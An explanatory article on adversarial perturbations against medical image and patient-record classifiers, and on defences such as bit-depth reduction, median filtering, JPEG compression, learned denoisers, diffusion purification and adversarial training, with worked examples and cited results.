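# Input sanitisation and smoothing as defences against adversarial perturbations in medical imaging and tabular models

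## Adversarial perturbations and the clinical models they affect

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. Machine-learning researchers drew attention to the effect in 2013 and 2014, using photographs and handwritten digits. After a change too faint for a person to notice, a neural network that had labelled a picture correctly would give it a different label with high confidence. The same failure occurs in networks that grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays or sort moles into benign and malignant. Models that use patient records instead of images have a similar problem.

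Two families of defence act on the input, usually without changing the model. Input sanitisation transforms the scan or record before it reaches the model to try to remove the perturbation. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It can come with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size will change the result. To judge either defence, readers need some idea of what an attacker can do and how researchers measure the damage.

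### Classifiers, losses and the attack budget

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one of several classes. For a greyscale image, $d$ is the number of pixels, and for a patient record it is the number of fields. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and returns the class with the highest probability. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. If the network assigns the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and at 0.1 it is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

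More exactly, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that the classifier $h$ gets $x+\delta$ wrong while the size of $\delta$ stays within an attack budget $\varepsilon$:

$$h(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size. For example, an image of three pixels, with intensities from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might be changed by the perturbation $(0.03, -0.04, 0)$. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any pixel, 0.04. Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. Its ℓ0 norm (strictly a count) is the number of pixels that changed, 2.

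On a full-sized image, these rules can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Suppose every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale X-ray, with intensities scaled from 0 to 1, moves by one grey level out of 255. The ℓ∞ norm is 0.004, the ℓ2 norm is 0.88 and the ℓ0 count is 50,176. If a single pixel flips from black to white instead, all three values are 1. The single-pixel change is slightly larger in ℓ2, 255 times larger in ℓ∞ and 50,176 times smaller in ℓ0. A claim of robustness "at ε" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing both the norm and the pixel scale. Some researchers rescale intensities to run from −1 to 1, where the same ε is half as large a change.

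Most medical experiments use ℓ∞ attacks. There is less evidence on ℓ0 attacks, and it is mixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that changing one pixel could produce adversarial images in nearly every type of medical dataset tested. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* cites an experiment in which a one-pixel attack reduced a model's accuracy by only 2 to 3%, while a gradient attack on the same dataset reduced it by 36%. These findings are compatible because a one-pixel attack can succeed on some images in a dataset without lowering the model's overall accuracy much.

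### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear score. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The attacker may move each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The best move is to push every input up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, so that every term helps:

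$$s(x+\delta)-s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

The limit on each pixel's change stays fixed, but the total change in the score grows with the number of pixels. Suppose the weights for the 224 × 224 X-ray have an average absolute size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is one grey level, 1/255. The score then moves by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.97. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, raising a patient's score from −1 to 0.97 raises the predicted chance of disease from 27% to 72%, even though no pixel has changed by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

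Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, or about 0.009, which is 224 times smaller than the attacker's. A model can therefore pass any amount of testing on noisy scans and still fail against the attack.

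Medical networks show the same gap between adversarial and random changes. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) took adversarial perturbations for retinal photographs and shuffled the pixel changes into random positions, which keeps every change the same size but destroys the pattern. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. The models' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 with the intact perturbation, but only to 0.85 with the shuffled one.

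Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the linear account to apply, because their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one rival account, in which networks learn features that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. The attack derived from the linear account works even if that account is incomplete.

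### One step or many

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel brightens, and one backward pass through the network yields the whole list. FGSM keeps only the signs and spends the full budget in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x),y)\big).$$

For a truly linear model this is the best possible ℓ∞ attack. For a curved one the gradient at the starting point goes stale along the way. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

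$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the image to the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In ℓ∞, it does this by clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. With $\varepsilon=0.004$, a pixel that starts at 0.500 can rise no higher than 0.504, so if a step would take it to 0.505, the projection sets it to 0.504. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the attack from several such points.

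A model's measured accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked a melanoma classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, was 87.6%. Its robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget, was 30.0% under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robustness. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, since a better attack within the same budget can only lower it.

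In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative, but some defences use gradient masking, which makes them uninformative without correcting the model's errors. Exposing these defences takes an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

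### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD as written above are white-box attacks because they need the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can make a query-based attack, submitting images and using the model's outputs to refine the perturbation. The attacker can also make a transferred attack by training a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and sending the resulting images to the target model.

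In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested white-box and transferred PGD attacks on models that detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and melanoma. The models used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02.

| Accuracy in Finlayson and colleagues' tests | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
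|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The transferred results somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because the substitute had the same architecture as the target and came from the same training data. Bortsova and colleagues, who consider transfer the most realistic threat to medical systems, varied those conditions. They found that the biggest factor was pre-training on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs that many medical developers use as a starting point. On retinal images, when target and substitute had both ImageNet pre-training and the same architecture, the target's AUC dropped from 0.94 to 0.00. With different architectures, it still dropped to 0.24. When both networks started from random weights, the attack transferred less well, and the target's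 AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.44. The pattern was milder on chest X-rays and reversed on lymph-node slides, where pre-training had not improved clean performance either.

Training the substitute on different patients also weakened the attack substantially, even when both sets of patients came from the same source. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid relying only on standard pre-trained networks and public data. Following that advice can reduce performance, since pre-training raised the AUC on the retinal task from 0.86 to 0.94.

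Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) continue the work on transferable attacks in *LatAtk*. They train a generator that confines the perturbation to the lesion and targets the image regions that most affect a substitute model's decision. They report better transfer than earlier methods on skin and retinal images.

### Who would alter a scan, and where

Finlayson and colleagues followed their preprint with a 2019 article in *Science* that covers financial incentives as much as neural networks. They cite an estimate that puts American medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. They expect insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for a procedure, and drug regulators to accept an algorithm's reading of trial images. The people who supply the images, and so already have the files, would then have a motive to alter them.

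Their examples follow the path of an image through the system. When the image is taken, an eye doctor could stick a small printed pattern on the camera lens so that an outside grading system classifies every patient as positive. Such an adversarial patch is visible and exceeds any small ℓ∞ budget, so it belongs to a different threat model from the rest of this discussion. Transferred patches reduced the three classifiers' accuracy to below 10%, while control patches cut from real images left it at 67.5% or higher. Checks for later edits to the file would miss the patch because it is already in the original image.

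The next possible point of attack is the image archive and the network around it. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers, and they note that DICOM, the standard for storing and sending scans, predates serious concern about security. The figure is stronger evidence of poor protection than of an attack route, because someone who can read an image cannot necessarily overwrite it.

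Adversarial perturbations could also support false claims for payment. A dermatologist could perturb photographs of borderline moles so that the insurer's model approves surgery. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. Insurers have the opposite incentive, and one obliged to cover eye surgery after a positive reading could perturb images of mild cases so that the model classifies them as negative. A company running a cancer trial could use perturbations to make tumours appear smaller.

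Even in a claim without images, a provider can choose billing codes that are each truthful but together bring an unusually high payment. Finlayson and colleagues think this practice, already common, arguably counts as an adversarial attack on reimbursement software. Patients and data-entry clerks have similar opportunities to manipulate inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) studies perturbed answers to medical questionnaires, which have the added constraint that they must remain medically plausible.

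Finlayson and colleagues argue that a perturbed scan would be harder to detect than a scan swapped in from another person. They say that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs identify people almost as well as fingerprints do, so a database check could catch a swapped image, whereas a perturbed image still belongs to the right patient. They add that specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so a wrong answer in such a case is hard to recognise as tampering. Their reasoning is plausible but remains a forecast, since they label the imaging scenarios hypothetical and document no real one.

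### Are medical images easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical image models are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than models trained on everyday photographs. Across retinal, chest and skin images, PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255 brought accuracy below 1%. They cited earlier work in which attacks on everyday photographs generally needed more than 8/255.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the 8/255 figure comes from targeted attacks, which have to force one particular wrong label, while Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but with ImageNet's thousand classes, forcing a chosen label is much harder than forcing any error. Some unknown part of the eightfold gap therefore comes from the choice of goal. One of the medical models, the chest X-ray classifier,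 was also weak even before any attack, with 94% clean accuracy but an AUC of only 0.61, not far above guessing.

Ma and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that medical images are full of biological texture, which may spread the network's sensitivity over areas unrelated to the disease. They conceded that this was only part of the answer, because many everyday photographs are textured too. They put more weight on the size of the networks, which they considered far too large for the task. Developers take a network built to distinguish a thousand kinds of object and use it to distinguish two kinds of X-ray. In plots of the loss around sample images, it rose very steeply for medical images and stayed fairly flat for everyday ones.

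Later work partly supports the point about size. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared a plain five-layer network with ResNets of 8 to 50 layers. All scored between 96% and 98% on clean chest X-rays. Under the same PGD attack, the five-layer network scored 88.4% and ResNet-50 scored 0.8%. The small network also did better on skin images and on cross-sectional retinal scans (OCT). But it differs from a ResNet in design as well as size, and larger ResNets were not always less robust. On skin images, the 20-layer version did worse than the 50-layer one.

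Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, attribute the fragility to the data instead. They define "label sharpness" as, roughly, how alike two images can be and still carry different labels. Radiological datasets have more of it than everyday photographs do, as one would expect when a diagnosis can depend on a faint shadow, and models trained on sharper datasets were less robust. This is a correlation, and model size could also play a part. If label sharpness is the main cause, however, choosing a smaller network will have limited benefit. The claim that medical models are more fragile now has some support that does not depend on Ma and colleagues' mismatched comparison, though the factor of eight remains unreliable.

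Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors could tell perturbed medical images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98, apparently because the perturbations disturbed wide areas outside the lesion. But these attacks were static, in that the attacker targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. Ma and colleagues expected that attacks focused on diseased regions might be harder to detect, and *LatAtk* is roughly that kind of attack.

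### Adversarial training, the defence to beat

The standard defence changes the model. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answer on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

in which $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, in practice a run of PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. A 20-step attack adds twenty gradient computations to every training step, so the method is slow.

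Training on perturbed images works as a defence only if the perturbations are adversarial. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on FGSM images. Training on random changes of the same size left the error at 86.2%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used the stronger PGD attack and reached 89% robust accuracy on digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

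Adversarial training can make medical image models much more robust, but it sometimes greatly reduces their accuracy on clean images. Before adversarial training, Rodriguez and colleagues' ResNet-50 for chest X-rays had 96.9% clean accuracy and almost none under attack. Afterwards, it kept 61.1% against PGD with ten times the budget, and its clean accuracy fell to 89.9%. On the retinal scans, a 32-layer network's clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 62.8%, which would be too low for any clinic. Dong and colleagues call adversarial training the most effective defence available and write that it generally preserves performance on clean inputs, but Rodriguez and colleagues' figures do not support the second claim. The advantage of small networks also faded after adversarial training, and ResNet-50 performed best on the retinal scans.

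Adversarial training also requires access to the training images and the weights, and permission to change the weights. A hospital that bought its classifier as a finished product may have none of these, but it can still process scans before the classifier receives them.

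## How input sanitisation works

Input sanitisation places a transformation $T$ between the incoming image and the model. With $f$ standing for the trained model (the classifier $h$ above, or any other), the system computes $f(T(x))$ in place of $f(x)$, and the weights of $f$ stay as they were. For an image with correct label $y$, the defender wants

$$f(T(x+\delta))=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(T(x))=y ,$$

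so that the answer is right with or without a perturbation. Neither equation requires $T$ to restore the original pixels. It can coarsen or soften the image quite visibly, as long as the model still gives the right answer.

Two papers tested most of the simple sanitisers. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested cropping, coarser intensities, JPEG compression and two ways of rebuilding an image from parts. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested coarser intensities and several filters. Both papers used everyday photographs. The attacks in the results below were static, meaning they were computed against $f$ without knowledge of $T$.

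Attack detection can use the same tools as sanitisation, but it produces an alarm instead of a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues designed their filters for detection. They run the model on the raw image and on the filtered one, and flag the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) combines detection and sanitisation by denoising only the images that a detector has flagged, because denoising every image can blur the clean ones.

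Input sanitisation applies $T$ to one patient's image at the moment of prediction, whereas adversarial training changes the weights of $f$ and leaves the image alone. In research on poisoned training data, "sanitisation" has a different meaning: removing corrupted examples before training starts. Randomised smoothing relies on a vote over noisy copies of the image, not on cleaning it. Some versions put a denoiser in front of the model, but *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains that the denoiser is meant to remove the noise the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation.

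### Rounding the intensities

An 8-bit greyscale image has 256 possible intensities per pixel. Bit-depth reduction cuts this to $2^i$, where $i$ is less than 8. Xu and colleagues scale the intensities to run from 0 to 1, multiply by $2^i-1$, round to the nearest whole number and divide by $2^i-1$. With four bits, this leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the original scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation disappears from a pixel if the clean and perturbed intensities round to the same level.

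In a 3 × 3 patch of even tissue with an intensity of 100, an attacker can create a checkerboard of 104s and 96s by adding 4 to the centre and corner pixels and subtracting 4 from the others. Four-bit rounding removes the checkerboard because it turns 96, 100 and 104 all into 102. It also removes the change if the attacker adds 4 to all nine pixels. An untampered patch might instead have a centre pixel with an intensity of 180, representing a microcalcification, a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer on a mammogram. That pixel rounds to 187 and remains easy to see.

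That result depends on how close the tissue's intensity is to a rounding boundary. If the tissue had been at 110, close to a boundary, the checkerboard's 106 and 114 would have become 102 and 119, increasing the difference between neighbouring pixels from 8 levels to 17. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns more generally that a poorly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation. Finer rounding damages the image less but also removes less of the perturbation. With five bits, the 96s and 104s in the original patch become 99s and 107s, so the checkerboard survives.

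Xu and colleagues justify rounding on the grounds that people can recognise most pictures, such as a photograph of a dog, with far fewer intensities than the file contains. This justification is weaker for medical scans, because many X-ray and CT systems record 12 bits or more per pixel to capture faint differences in density that can matter.

### Blurring and median filtering

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels in its neighbourhood. A mean filter weights them all equally, and a Gaussian filter gives more weight to those near the centre. Papers often call Gaussian filtering "Gaussian smoothing", but it is a different technique from randomised smoothing.

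In the checkerboard patch, five pixels are 4 too high and four are 4 too low, so the errors mostly cancel and a 3 × 3 mean filter leaves the centre only 4/9, or about 0.44, too high. When all nine pixels are 4 too high, the average is 104 and the filter removes none of the error. The filter also lowers the bright pixel from 180 to about 109 and raises its neighbours to the same value, so a sharp speck 80 levels above the background becomes a smudge about 9 levels above it.

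A median filter sorts the nine intensities and replaces the centre pixel with the fifth. For the checkerboard, the fifth is 104, so the centre does not change. For the bright pixel, the fifth is 100, so the filter removes the speck. It would also remove a 2 × 2 block of bright pixels, since no 3 × 3 window contains more than four of them.

| Centre pixel after the transformation | Clean tissue (100) | Checkerboard (104) | Uniform +4 (104) | Bright speck (180) |
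|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 102 | 102 | 102 | 187 |
| 3 × 3 mean | 100 | 100.4 | 104 | 108.9 |
| 3 × 3 Gaussian (weights 4, 2 and 1 out of 16) | 100 | 100 | 104 | 120 |
| 3 × 3 median | 100 | 104 | 104 | 100 |

Median filters remove isolated black and white pixels well while keeping the edges of objects sharp. This makes them effective against ℓ0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount. However, a microcalcification looks much the same as one of those pixels, and the nine intensities in a 3×3 filter window are not enough to distinguish them.

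Xu and colleagues also tested non-local means, which searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around each pixel and averages them. Averaging cancels random noise but preserves edges, because the filter averages each edge with similar ones. An unusual patch has few close matches, so the filter changes it little. This should preserve odd-looking lesions, but also odd-looking pixels altered by an attack.

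The table gives some of their results on ImageNet photographs, with 100 images per attack. BIM, the basic iterative method, is a close predecessor of PGD. Here it changed pixels by about one grey level. The Carlini–Wagner attacks search for the smallest perturbation that forces a chosen wrong label, measured by ℓ2 norm or by the number of pixels changed.

| Accuracy in Xu and colleagues' static tests | Clean images | BIM (ℓ∞) | Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | Carlini–Wagner (ℓ0) |
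|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitiser | 69.7% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4-bit rounding | 68.0% | 4% | 84% | 38% |
| 2 × 2 median | 65.4% | 28% | 81% | 85% |
| Non-local means | 65.4% | 25% | 87% | 43% |

The median filter is best against the ℓ0 attack, as the patch example suggests. It also does well against the ℓ2 attack, even though the checkerboard survived filtering. This is partly because real perturbations are less regular than a checkerboard. The window size also matters. A 2 × 2 window on the checkerboard always contains two 104s and two 96s, and Xu and colleagues break ties by taking the higher value, so every pixel becomes 104. This removes the pattern and leaves the image slightly brighter.

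None of the three defends well against BIM, even though the attack is not designed to evade them. BIM continues to perturb the input after the model misclassifies it, whereas the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack keeps the perturbation as small as possible. The model's average confidence in the wrong label was 99.7% under BIM, compared with 76% under Carlini–Wagner. Weakening the perturbation slightly is therefore probably enough to reverse a Carlini–Wagner attack but not a BIM attack. The BIM results matter most for medical imaging because most medical experiments use PGD, a closely related attack.

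### JPEG compression

JPEG rounds too, but it rounds patterns instead of pixels. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, describe the steps. The encoder converts a colour image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, with a coefficient $C$ for the strength of each. The encoder then rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step $q$:

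$$\hat C = q\cdot\mathrm{round}(C/q).$$

The rounding steps are larger for fine patterns because people are less likely to notice the loss of fine detail. Decoding turns the rounded coefficients back into pixels.

Zhang and Gao measured how strongly perturbations affect each of the 64 coefficients in 10,000 photographs and used the results to design their own steps. They chose a step of 16 for coefficients that mostly carry image content and 50 for those that mostly carry perturbation. A step of 50 removes a checkerboard of +3 and −3 on a flat 8 × 8 block, because its largest coefficient is about 20 and rounds to zero. A checkerboard of +4 and −4 has a largest coefficient of about 26, just over half a step, so it rounds up to 50 and the pattern becomes nearly twice as strong. Adding 4 to the whole block changes only the flat-tone coefficient, by 32, which is exactly two steps of 16, so rounding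 preserves that change in full.

Rounding removes much of the bright speck. A single pixel 80 levels brighter than its surroundings changes all 64 coefficients, typically by about 10 and never by more than 20. The changes to the fine patterns all round to zero at a step of 50, and some of the other changes round to zero at a step of 16.

Zhang and Gao derive the step of 16 from the attack budget. A perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can move a coefficient by at most $8\varepsilon$, so a step of $16\varepsilon$, which is 16 when $\varepsilon$ is one grey level, limits the movement to half a step. This is a sensible way to choose a step, but it doesn't guarantee that rounding removes the perturbation, because a smaller movement can still change the rounded value if the clean coefficient isn't near a multiple of $q$. For example, a coefficient of 39 rounds to 32, but an attacker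 who raises it by 3 makes it round to 48.

Stronger JPEG compression removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image. Zhang and Gao report that ordinary JPEG causes an abrupt loss of accuracy on clean images at high compression and still fails to stop the attacks. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which compression at quality 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks with a budget of 16/255. Guo and colleagues used much milder compression, at quality 75.

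### Rebuilding the image from a sample of pixels

Total-variation minimisation discards much of the image and fills in the gaps as simply as possible. Guo and colleagues drop each pixel with probability 0.5. Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for every pixel they keep and a 0 for every pixel they drop. They then look for the image $z$ that minimises

$$\|m\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The first term holds $z$ close to the input at the kept pixels. The total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(z)$, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, so it is small for smooth images and large for speckled ones. The weight $\lambda$, 0.03 in the experiments, sets the balance between the two terms. Because the defender draws a new mask every time, the attacker cannot know in advance which pixels will be kept.

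In its simplest form, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between adjacent pixels. The 3 × 3 checkerboard has 12 adjacent pairs that each differ by 8, so its total variation is 96. The uniform shift adds 0, so minimising total variation does not remove it. The bright speck differs from each of its four neighbours by 80, which gives 320. The smoothness term therefore penalises the microcalcification more than three times as heavily as the checkerboard. The requirement to stay close to the input helps preserve the speck, but only if the mask keeps that pixel. The mask drops it half the time, and the smoothest replacement is then 100, the same value as its neighbours.

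Guo and colleagues' other method, image quilting, replaces overlapping 5 × 5 pixel pieces of the image with the most similar pieces from a library of a million, all cut from clean photographs. The result contains none of the original pixels, so none that the attacker altered. In a hospital, the library would need to contain examples of each kind of lesion, or quilting would replace a rare finding with the most similar common tissue.

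Against static attacks on a ResNet-50 with 76% clean accuracy, total-variation minimisation and quilting each gave 30 to 40% accuracy. Averaging the model's predictions over 30 random crops gave 40 to 60%, perhaps because the network had been trained on crops. When Guo and colleagues trained new networks on transformed images, quilting stopped 80 to 90% of attacks computed against the old network. Retraining loses much of sanitisation's convenience, though, because a hospital with a finished product can't do it. The retrained networks also had only 65 to 70% accuracy on clean images.

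### Learned denoisers and autoencoders

All the sanitisers so far apply the same rule to every type of image. A learned sanitiser can instead be fitted to the type of image it will process. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and rebuilds the image from it. The autoencoder is trained on images without attacks to minimise the average squared difference between each image and its reconstruction, $\|x-AE(x)\|_2^2$.

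The method assumes that real chest X-rays occupy a tiny, fairly smooth region, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Adversarial images probably lie just off it. The short code cannot store arbitrary pixel patterns, so the autoencoder's output should land on or near the manifold, close to the image that the attacker started from. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how MagNet first rejects images that change too much during reconstruction, then passes the reconstructions of the rest to the classifier. The rejection step catches large perturbations, and the reconstruction is meant to repair small ones.

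"Normal" here means free from tampering, so a diseased scan can count as normal. But an autoencoder trained mostly on healthy scans may learn to rebuild diseased tissue as healthy. Some radiology researchers exploit this effect by training only on healthy scans and treating whatever the network fails to rebuild as a possible lesion.

The squared-error loss makes small lesions especially easy to lose. In a 224 × 224 image, erasing a one-pixel microcalcification that is 80 grey levels brighter than its surroundings adds $80^2/50{,}176$, or about 0.13, to the average squared error. Getting every pixel wrong by one grey level adds 1, about eight times as much, even though the change is invisible.

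Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found a different problem with pixel-based losses. A denoiser trained to match clean pixels leaves a small remnant of the perturbation, which grows as it passes through the classifier's layers and can still produce a wrong answer. They therefore train the denoiser to match the classifier's response. If $\hat x$ is the denoised image and $f_l$ is the output of the classifier's layer $l$, the loss is

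$$L=\|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\|_1 .$$

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes three versions of the denoiser, each trained with a different loss. The first compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, the second compares the raw class scores, and the third uses the ordinary classification loss, so it needs correct labels. Only the denoiser's weights change during training. The method won the defence track of a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

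This loss also helps preserve small lesions. If a lesion determines the classifier's answer, deleting it changes $f_l$ a great deal, however few pixels it covers. The loss protects only findings that this classifier uses, so a denoiser built around a pneumonia model might still erase a small tumour. Training also requires the classifier's internal outputs, which a vendor may not provide, whereas MagNet needs only images.

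### Diffusion purification

Purification is a form of sanitisation in which a generative model rebuilds the input from what it has learned of normal data. The strongest recent versions use diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to clean images. A trained diffusion model can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) presents DiffPure, which instead starts from the possibly attacked image, adds a moderate amount of noise and then removes it.

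Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, give the formulas in their standard form. After $t$ steps of added noise, the image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1, when the image is almost untouched, and drops towards 0, when almost nothing but noise is left. The purifier stops at a chosen step $t^*$ and works backwards:

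$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-k_t\,\eta_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}+\sigma_t z, \qquad k_t=\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta_s$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$. The network $\eta_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current image. The formula subtracts a fraction $k_t$ of that estimate, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. After $t^*$ rounds, the image is clean enough to classify.

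The choice of $t^*$ largely decides whether the method works. Suppose $\bar\alpha_{t^*}=0.9$, with intensities rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In each pixel, the added noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the checkerboard's steps of 4 grey levels have shrunk to 0.03, less than a tenth of that. But an adversarial perturbation works through many pixels at once. On a 224 × 224 image, it would still shift a linear score whose weights matched its pattern by about 21 times the typical effect of the noise. The reverse process therefore has to remove the pattern. Reducing that ratio from 21 to 1 by noise alone would require $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ to be about 0.02, which would leave hardly any of the image.

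At the milder setting, the bright speck is 1.9 standard deviations brighter than its surroundings. In an image with 50,176 pixels, about 1,500 would be that bright by chance. The denoiser cannot distinguish a real isolated speck from these, so it will tend to remove it. A cluster of specks, or a lesion many pixels wide, is much more likely to survive because such patterns rarely occur by chance.

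Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images converge as the noise increases. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content of the image. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image belongs to the same class as the original. They illustrate this with data in two clusters, around 1 and −1. With enough noise, a point that starts near 1 can end up closer to −1, and the reverse process then carries it to −1. Similarly, purification could turn a scan that shows disease into one that does not. A radiologist may find this harder to notice than blurring, because the purified image may look like a good-quality scan.

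Several teams have tried to improve this trade-off. Some steer the reverse process towards the input image, according to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), which also mentions a test of DiffPure on slides of metastatic tissue. Nguyen and colleagues use more noise, then correct the result so that it is close enough to the input to keep its class but far enough away to lose the perturbation. Huang and colleagues add more noise to patterns that are weak in the input image, mostly fine ones, and leave the coarse patterns largely unchanged. Their version had 94.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.5% for DiffPure and 94.7% with no purification. On a mammogram, however, a microcalcification would be among the weak, fine patterns that receive more noise.

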